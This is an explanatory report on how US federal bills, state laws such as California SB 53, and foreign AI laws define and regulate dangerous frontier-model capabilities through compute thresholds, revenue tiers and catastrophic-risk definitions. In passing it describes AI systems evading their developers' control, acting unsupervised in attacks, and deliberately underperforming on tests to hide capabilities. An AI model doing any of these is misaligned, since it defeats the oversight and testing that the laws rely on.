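# How national AI laws treat dangerous capabilities and their growth

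## The laws and bills, and where each stands

Laws on dangerous AI capabilities address the risk that the most powerful AI models could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks, or keep running after their developer tries to stop them. A much larger body of law covers problems with ordinary AI products, such as biased hiring software and chatbots that mislead children. In September 2025, California enacted the first American law on catastrophic dangers from the largest models. New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union and South Korea have broader AI laws with parts on very large models. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has enacted nothing comparable. It has several bills, some drafts and many announcements, all of which people tend to discuss as if they were rules.

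Most of these texts apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models above a size threshold that lawmakers set. They usually set it in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's output improves, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years, but developers finish in months by using enormous numbers of specialized chips. California's law uses this threshold, which Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) writes out as 100 septillion operations. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bipartisan bill in Congress, uses it too. Compute is only a proxy for what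 a model can do, but it appeals to lawmakers because a developer can count it before anybody has tested the model.

### Capability, risk, incident and harm

Suppose a model can read the code of a hospital's billing software and find a flaw that the software's makers missed. This is a capability, and a dangerous one if it could lead to large-scale harm. A tester can confirm it in a laboratory, and the model has it whether or not anyone abuses it.

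Risk combines the chance that someone abuses the capability with how bad the result would be. Risk can change while the capability stays the same. For example, it falls if the developer tells the hospital about the flaw and the hospital fixes it, and it rises if a thief copies the model's weights.

Then a criminal, or the model itself acting without supervision, uses the flaw to break into the hospital's network. The break-in is an incident, meaning an event with a date that somebody can report. The harm is what the hospital and its patients suffer as a result, such as lost money or records, cancelled operations, or perhaps a death. If the staff catch the intruder within a minute, the incident may cause no harm.

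Legal texts often conflate capabilities, risks, incidents and harms, which matters because a legal duty has to be triggered by one of them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses all four. Large developers would have to publish a plan explaining how they judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to report any "critical safety incident", which could be the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Even this fairly careful bill mixes two of the categories, because its list of incidents includes harm from a catastrophe that has already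 happened.

Other bills would apply only after harm has occurred. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists two such bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) over hacking.

A lawsuit would come too late to prevent harm to the hospital. A ban on the capability itself would also restrict the hospital's own security team, which wants to use the same model to find the hospital's security flaws before an attacker does.

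### How a text becomes binding

A politician can speak of "my AI bill" long before there is a bill, and for years before it binds anybody.

The earliest stage is an announcement. On September 3, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill that *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called "forthcoming legislation". They introduced it twenty days later, and the wording had changed by then. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says only "exceeds". The summary's wording would therefore set a lower threshold for a criminal offense.

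The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft, a full text circulated for comment but not filed. It has "DISCUSSION DRAFT" in brackets at the top and blanks for the bill number and the statement of purpose.

An introduced bill has no legal force. The committee assigned to it normally holds a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Both chambers must pass identical wording, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, both on July 23, 2026.

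An enacted law's requirements may not apply immediately. Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers only from 2028. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

Executive orders and accords do not go through the legislature. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it, and it cannot give agencies powers over private companies that Congress never granted. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). His order of June 2026 created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial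 Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

A voluntary accord is weaker still, because a company can break it without breaking the law. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed one with Trump. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

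### The main instruments

Of the ten texts that matter most here, five are laws, and none of the five is a US federal law.

| Instrument | Date | Sponsor or origin | Status, early December 2026 | Danger it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 23, 2026 | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Introduced bill, in House committees; Trahan is rewriting it | Catastrophic risk: weapons help, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evasion of control |
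| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 29, 2025 | Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Introduced bill, referred to a Senate committee | Threats to national security and public safety from advancing capabilities |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | September 23, 2026 | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Introduced bill in both chambers | AI that exceeds human ability or could disempower humanity |
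| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23, 2026 | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced bill | Systems that nobody can shut down during a catastrophe |
| Human Control Over AI Act | In news reports by November 2026 | Rep. Ro Khanna (D) | Announced only | AI systems that build more capable AI systems |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | State Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Law, in force | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
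| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | State Sen. Andrew Gounardes (D) and Assemblymember Alex Bores (D) | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Large-scale harm from frontier models |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Illinois General Assembly | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | European Commission proposal | Law, in stages | Systemic risk from the most capable general-purpose models, among many other matters |
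| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | National Assembly | Law, in force | Risks from very large models and from high-impact uses |

This report on national laws also covers U.S. state laws because they are the country's binding rules on these dangers, and the federal bills copy them or would displace them.

The copying is deliberate. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at the news service The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modeled on them would therefore meet less resistance from industry. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the approach "reverse federalism," in which enough matching state laws amount to a national standard before Congress acts.

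The federal bills differ considerably in scope. Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Secretary of Energy run an evaluation program for advanced AI. The bill has one cosponsor from each party, according to Legisletter's page of the same title. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down.

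Sanders and Casar's bill goes furthest because, in addition to the permanent ban, it would pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Even sympathetic groups hesitate to support the pause. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) but asked for "a more measured approach".

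### The Great American AI Act and its pieces

The FRONTIER Act began as one part of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. By then, Illinois legislators had passed their frontier bill and the White House had issued an order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose cyberattack ability was unprecedented.

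The draft was 269 pages long. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes four parts: rules for frontier models, data on how AI is changing work, cybersecurity, and research. In exchange for federal rules, the draft would preempt state laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same matter. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but that as written it was worse than nothing because of its effect on the states.

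As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into smaller bills that each fit one committee's subject. Saxena (2026) counts eleven bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, but does not make clear whether they are the whole package or only the share that the House Science Committee approved in July. The frontier-model rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went chiefly to Energy and Commerce. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) confirms that the bill grew out of the larger framework. The bill is easy to confuse with the draft; Crowell & Moring, for example, dates the FRONTIER Act to June, the month of the draft.

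In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a recombined package on the House floor in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process", he told an industry conference. News coverage from late November and early December reports a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act but no hearing or markup.

Trahan published an outline of the new version on November 19, but not the full text. Stronger state laws would remain in force, and federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that developers would also face disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which would leave the bill without its Republican author shortly before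 it needs Republican votes.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. AI played some part in the result. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Democrats' large majorities are not enough to pass a contested bill over the president's opposition. In the Senate, they are four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most legislation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. On the count so far, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

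Trump has given little indication that he would sign binding rules on frontier models. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he favors "self-policing" by the companies. He does sign bipartisan bills. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on December 3 he approved a permitting law under which new data centers must have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. That law covers electricity costs and construction but does not regulate the models.

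Congress also has no agreed text to send him. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill. Federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a kill switch all have backers. Lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or even whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

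Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a group that wants audits for all frontier developers, still sees "real dealmaking potential." Some Republicans have shown interest. Moran, the Texas Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. WLRN reported in September that John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was helping to revise an AI safety bill from 2023.

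Every bill still pending when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to file it again under a new number.

Before then, the AI bills closest to passing concern hardware. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on December 4 that the last committee chairman had given his approval and that the final package was not yet public. The three bills aim to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to train frontier models. They would place no requirements on American developers concerning what their models can do.

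## How a law decides which models and developers it covers

A law that regulates AI developers has to specify which ones it covers. Many companies build or adapt AI models, but only a few of those models could plausibly help someone make a weapon. Nobody can be sure which ones without testing them, and requiring every company to test its models would burden the whole industry to find a handful.

Most of these laws and bills use two thresholds. The coverage threshold is an amount of training compute or money above which the law applies. Someone must then determine whether a covered model has a hazardous capability, meaning one that could cause mass harm, by comparing its test results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards begin. The federal bills give a number for the coverage threshold, but the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves the capability threshold to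 the developer.

### Counting operations

Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) shares the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Sanders and Casar's bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The EU also uses 10^25 as its threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

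The Sanders-Casar bill, which has the lower threshold, would also have much heavier consequences. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that passes 10^26 but has little money would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about safety incidents. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

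A developer can estimate training compute before switching on a single chip. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

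Legal duties can begin before there is a model to test. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* argues for the compute threshold in S. 2938 because compute is fairly easy to observe, while capability tests are imprecise. However, a developer that wants to avoid the law can also calculate how much compute it can use before the law applies.

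A model that is below the threshold after its first training run can still cross it through later training. Developers usually follow the first run with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The U.S. House of Representatives' text adds the compute for both to the original total. If the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

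The bill is less clear about cases where different companies do the two runs. Suppose a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and published for anyone to use. The startup uses 10^22 operations to train it to answer legal questions, adding less than a hundredth of one percent to the total. The finished model is over the threshold, but the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" such a model. A court could read this definition to include the startup or to cover only the original company.

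S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, covers anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, regardless of revenue. If fine-tuning a model for legal work counted as substantial modification, a three-person startup that did it would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day.

The two bills also treat specialized models differently. Suppose a company trains a model only on genetic sequences that is very good at designing viruses. The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The virus model probably doesn't meet that definition, however much compute the company used. S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would cover the virus model if its training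 exceeded that threshold. Biological models have typically needed far less compute, so in practice the model could fall outside both bills.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, such as improving the algorithms, cleaning up the training data, or training a small model on the answers of a large one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years.

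If the factor is 3, the same ability takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations after two years. A developer could then train a model as capable as today's frontier models and stay far below the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938. The Sanders-Casar threshold would still barely cover the model, and only for about another month. If the factor is 6, the requirement after two years is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, and the model would have dropped below all three thresholds after about 15 months. These factors are illustrative, and the real one is hard to measure and may differ from one ability to another. But with any factor well above 1, models as capable as today's frontier models fall below a fixed threshold within a few years.

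Biometric Update raises this objection to S. 2938 and adds that some high-risk systems might be below the threshold from the start. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after training. Many current models answer hard questions better when they use more computation, so a model under the threshold could become more dangerous if its user can afford to run it for longer.

Cheaper computing also creates the opposite problem, because as chips improve, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including some whose models are years behind the leaders. Regulators would want to raise the threshold if they worried about burdening those companies, or lower it if they worried about cheap copies of dangerous models.

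Whether a law should lower its threshold over time depends on whether the danger of a given ability fades. Hospitals can fix the software flaws that a model helps attackers exploit, but there's no equally quick fix for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, so the threshold for that kind of danger should fall as training gets cheaper.

### Who may change the number

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the bill's compute threshold or its money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

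This fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, and must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations now presented catastrophic risk, they would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

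One argument for the restriction is that an agency able to lower the threshold could bring hundreds of small developers under federal rules without a vote in Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". Under the restriction, small developers below 10^26 operations, whether cautious or reckless, could plan their businesses knowing that no regulator could lower the threshold to cover them.

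Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose an entirely new definition of an advanced system, such as one that uses a test of ability instead of compute. The new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution has to pass in the same way as a bill, so the clause saves Congress little work beyond drafting the definition.

The bill allows for the threshold becoming outdated by requiring the Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and to update the recommendation every year. The testing program would run for seven years. If compute needs fell by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 by the end. The threshold would stay the same unless Congress changed it.

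The Sanders-Casar bill would adjust its threshold fastest, because the secretary of the new department would revise it every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the first revision would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 to keep covering the same ability. Each cut would also bring models trained with less compute under the bill, which would ban training them while the pause lasted. University groups and small companies that were not considered dangerous under the original threshold could be covered a few years later. A threshold that falls every year is much easier to defend when developers who cross it have to file a report than when they are banned from training.

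### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act uses money to determine how much a covered developer must do. It has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
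| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization, a private body the government has licensed, to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The figures include a company's affiliates and are totals for the previous 36 months, so $50 million of revenue averages less than $17 million a year. The developer would determine its tier on the first day of each month. Spending counts regardless of how the company's accountants classify it, so a developer could not reach a lower tier by recording its training costs as long-term investments.

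The discussion draft of June 2026 had a simpler rule. Its main duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). That would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The FRONTIER Act also covers some developers with lower revenue. The draft's main duties would not have applied to a developer earning $200 million a year and spending $400 million a year on AI, but after three years that developer would be a large developer under the bill.

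In the bill's text, the tiers depend only on a developer's revenue and spending, although Saxena writes that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. Two companies with identical models could therefore have very different duties. A developer's size is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford audits and lawyers, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, defends the tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) by arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

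The requirement to meet both figures leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent $12 billion of it on training and sold nothing would exceed the top tier's spending threshold but, with no revenue, would stay in the bottom tier. It would not need a safety framework, an audit or outside verification, and it would have to publish a model report only when it deployed a model to others. If it built the most capable model in the world and used it only internally, its main duty would be to report a critical safety incident after one had happened. The bill's emergency powers would still apply, but officials could use them only after learning of an emergency.

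If the sponsors want to use spending to identify the most ambitious developers, they could let a company qualify on either revenue or spending. A startup with no sales but $12 billion to spend can afford the paperwork.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe in numbers of deaths and dollars, but it would leave large developers to decide, in the first instance, how close a covered model may come to enabling one. Each would have to publish a framework that identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" and explains how test results affect the decision to release a model or use it internally.

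The leading companies already classify their models by capability. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the cybersecurity level above High on its scale. The company began releasing the model two days later, after limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group. The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, for help with novel ones.

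These findings are some evidence that companies will apply their own thresholds even when the result is unwelcome. OpenAI gained nothing commercially by announcing that its new flagship model was dangerous enough to need restrictions, except perhaps some customers attracted by its reputation for dangerous power. Neither finding could have come from a compute count, because a model that is good at hacking and one that is good at biology can have the same count.

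The findings also can't be compared, because OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 are levels on the companies' own scales, which measure different dangers. Nothing requires a third company to use either scale. Each company also decided what should follow from its result. OpenAI could have set the threshold for Critical a little higher without breaking any law, and Astra might then have been rated High, with fewer restrictions.

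The FRONTIER Act would make the framework binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for a large developer that did not follow it. The developer would also have to use a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and then review them every year. The requirements must address how developers identify their thresholds, but the bill does not specify whether they must include a level of ability that no developer may exceed. The Under Secretary could probably set such a level, or could ask only that each developer explain its choice of thresholds.

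The developer could also loosen a threshold later. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days after that or any other significant change to its framework. Publishing the justification would embarrass a company that loosened a threshold just before a profitable launch, but it could do so after the launch.

A large developer's yearly auditor would report on whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, so a company with a very lax threshold could pass easily by following it. Only very large developers would have an independent verification organization judge whether the framework was adequate. The bill defines an adequate framework as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years could set its own threshold, and no outside body would have to judge whether it was too high.

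Developers have a fair argument for keeping some of this discretion. They know their models best, and a capability test written into a statute could be useless a year later. But they lose sales when a model crosses a threshold, which is a good reason to have someone else set the threshold.

### Giving the tests to government

S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy test AI models. Its program would include classified tests and teams of testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. These teams would try to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect outsiders to use. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks they found.

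The bill bars a developer from deploying a model only if the developer fails to take part in the program or to supply the information the department requests. Biometric Update describes this as pre-market approval, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates fully could release a model immediately after a very poor report. The department would use the results to recommend safeguards and future rules to Congress, so the bill is better understood as a way to collect evidence for a capability threshold than as a threshold itself.

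The Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The companies that profit from deployment would no longer make that decision. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar also proposed that a new agency monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise the removal of any it found. The Trump administration has rejected this arrangement more clearly than any other, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard.

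Government tests, like any others, would give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If testers ask a model to break into a network and it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. A criminal with a better method might succeed a week later. The model might also do worse on purpose. S. 2938 lists hiding "true capabilities" as a form of scheming, its term for a system deceiving the people who run it.

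According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told lawmakers that testing before release is important "but it is not enough", and urged them to pair it with reports of harm after release. S. 2938 has no standing system for such reports, but the FRONTIER Act does. It would require even the smallest developers it covers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

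## Catastrophic risk: weapons, cyberattacks and the size of the harm

Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties apply only to dangers that meet its definition of "catastrophic risk". A large developer's safety framework is a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and independent verification organizations would weigh a model's benefits against that risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if the risk were imminent.

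The U.S. House of Representatives text defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without supervision, or evades control. Trahan's rewrite may change parts of this definition.

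### How likely and how large

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone has died. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the size of the possible harm, and "foreseeable and material" describes how real the possibility must be. The bill defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material" and gives no minimum probability.

Suppose Model A has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an incident that kills 1,000 people, and Model B has a 90 percent chance of contributing to one that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is 10 for Model A and 36 for Model B. Under the bill, however, Model B poses no catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths do not exceed the threshold of 50. Model A does if a 1 percent chance is "material". Most people would probably think so when 1,000 lives are at stake, but a developer could argue otherwise, since the bill sets no minimum probability.

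The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the model doesn't have to be on sale. If a thief steals the weights from the developer's badly guarded server and sells them to a terrorist who uses them in an attack, the storage has contributed to the attack. The contribution has to matter, but it doesn't have to be the main cause, so it can still count when the terrorist supplies the motive, money and equipment.

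The bill appears to count deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the threshold. It doesn't combine casualties with property damage, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

Property includes intangible property, such as data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property. Without this exception, an incident that cut a trillion-dollar company's share price by 1 percent would count as a $10 billion catastrophe. Lost income is harder to classify. If a cyberattack stops a chain of hospitals from treating or billing patients for a month, most of the cost is money the hospitals never earned, and a court would have to decide whether that is a loss of property.

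The bill lets the Under Secretary account for inflation when raising the revenue and spending thresholds, but gives no such power over the size of the harm. The property threshold would therefore stay at $1 billion. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the threshold would become easier to reach over time.

### What the model has to do

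A large enough harm counts only if the model did something on the bill's list.

The model could have helped to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with "assistance that is not publicly available". This wording is careless, because if anyone can subscribe to a chatbot, its assistance is publicly available in the ordinary sense, and a developer could argue that nothing a popular chatbot does would count. The sponsors presumably meant help that a person could not get without AI. The exclusion for public information makes this clear by referring to sources "other than a foundation model". A court would probably read the two passages together, but it would be safer to repeat those words here.

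The model could also have carried out, without meaningful human oversight or intervention, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Comparing the model to a person avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but murder and theft still usually depend on intent, and there is no settled way to establish what a model intended.

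The list of crimes also leaves out carelessness. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant overnight misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A human operator who made the same mistake would more likely be charged with manslaughter, which is not on the list, than with murder. The agent also didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, so the 60 deaths would probably fall outside the definition, even though a frontier model caused them.

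A model that evades the control of its developer or user is on the list whether or not it commits a crime.

### What the definition excludes

The bill excludes risks from information that the public can already find, "in a substantially similar form", without using a foundation model. A developer shouldn't have to treat its model as a weapons risk just because the model can repeat information from a chemistry textbook.

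The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign governments, state governments or unlawful federal activity. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation, the damage would not count, however large. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in 2026 after the company questioned how the military was using its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

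The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. For example, if an airline's scheduling system uses a frontier model to write emails to passengers, and a bug elsewhere in the system causes an accident, the exclusion applies. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion adds little except reassurance for companies whose models are used in other people's products.

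### How the state laws compare

California wrote the definition of "catastrophic risk" that the others adapted. An early version of SB 53 had a separate term, "dangerous capabilities". Legislators merged it into "catastrophic risk" and added exemptions for public information, federal activity and share prices, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

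The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which incorporates the Illinois Senate's amendments. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the enacted Illinois law's definition as "virtually identical" to the other two.

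| Element | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315, engrossed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of incidents | One | One | One | One |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber | No cyber weapons | No cyber weapons | No cyber weapons |
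| Help with weapons | "Assistance that is not publicly available" in development or release | "Expert-level assistance" in creation or release | Same as California | Same as California |
| Unsupervised conduct | No meaningful human oversight or intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Same as California | Same as California |
| Models | Frontier models | Frontier models; all foundation models in the whistleblower rules | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier models |
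| Exclusions | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution, loss of share value | Same | Same | Same |

The most important difference between the state laws and the FRONTIER Act is how they treat cyber weapons. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware, directs every step of the attack and causes $3 billion of damage. The state laws do not list malware as a weapon. The attack also had human oversight, and the model did as its user asked. A regulator could argue that a gang's supervision is not "meaningful", but the most natural reading is that the attack falls outside the state definitions. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the model's help was not publicly available.

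Developers are already reporting dangerous hacking ability in their models, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't define a cyber weapon. The bill wouldn't ban code that both criminals and security teams can use, but a developer would have to decide whether producing it counts as helping with a weapon.

"Expert-level" and "not publicly available" are also different criteria. If a model gave a beginner a simple fact that is not public, that might count under the federal bill but not under the state laws. If it tutored the beginner as well as a professional would, using only published material, that would look more like "expert-level assistance" than like help that isn't publicly available.

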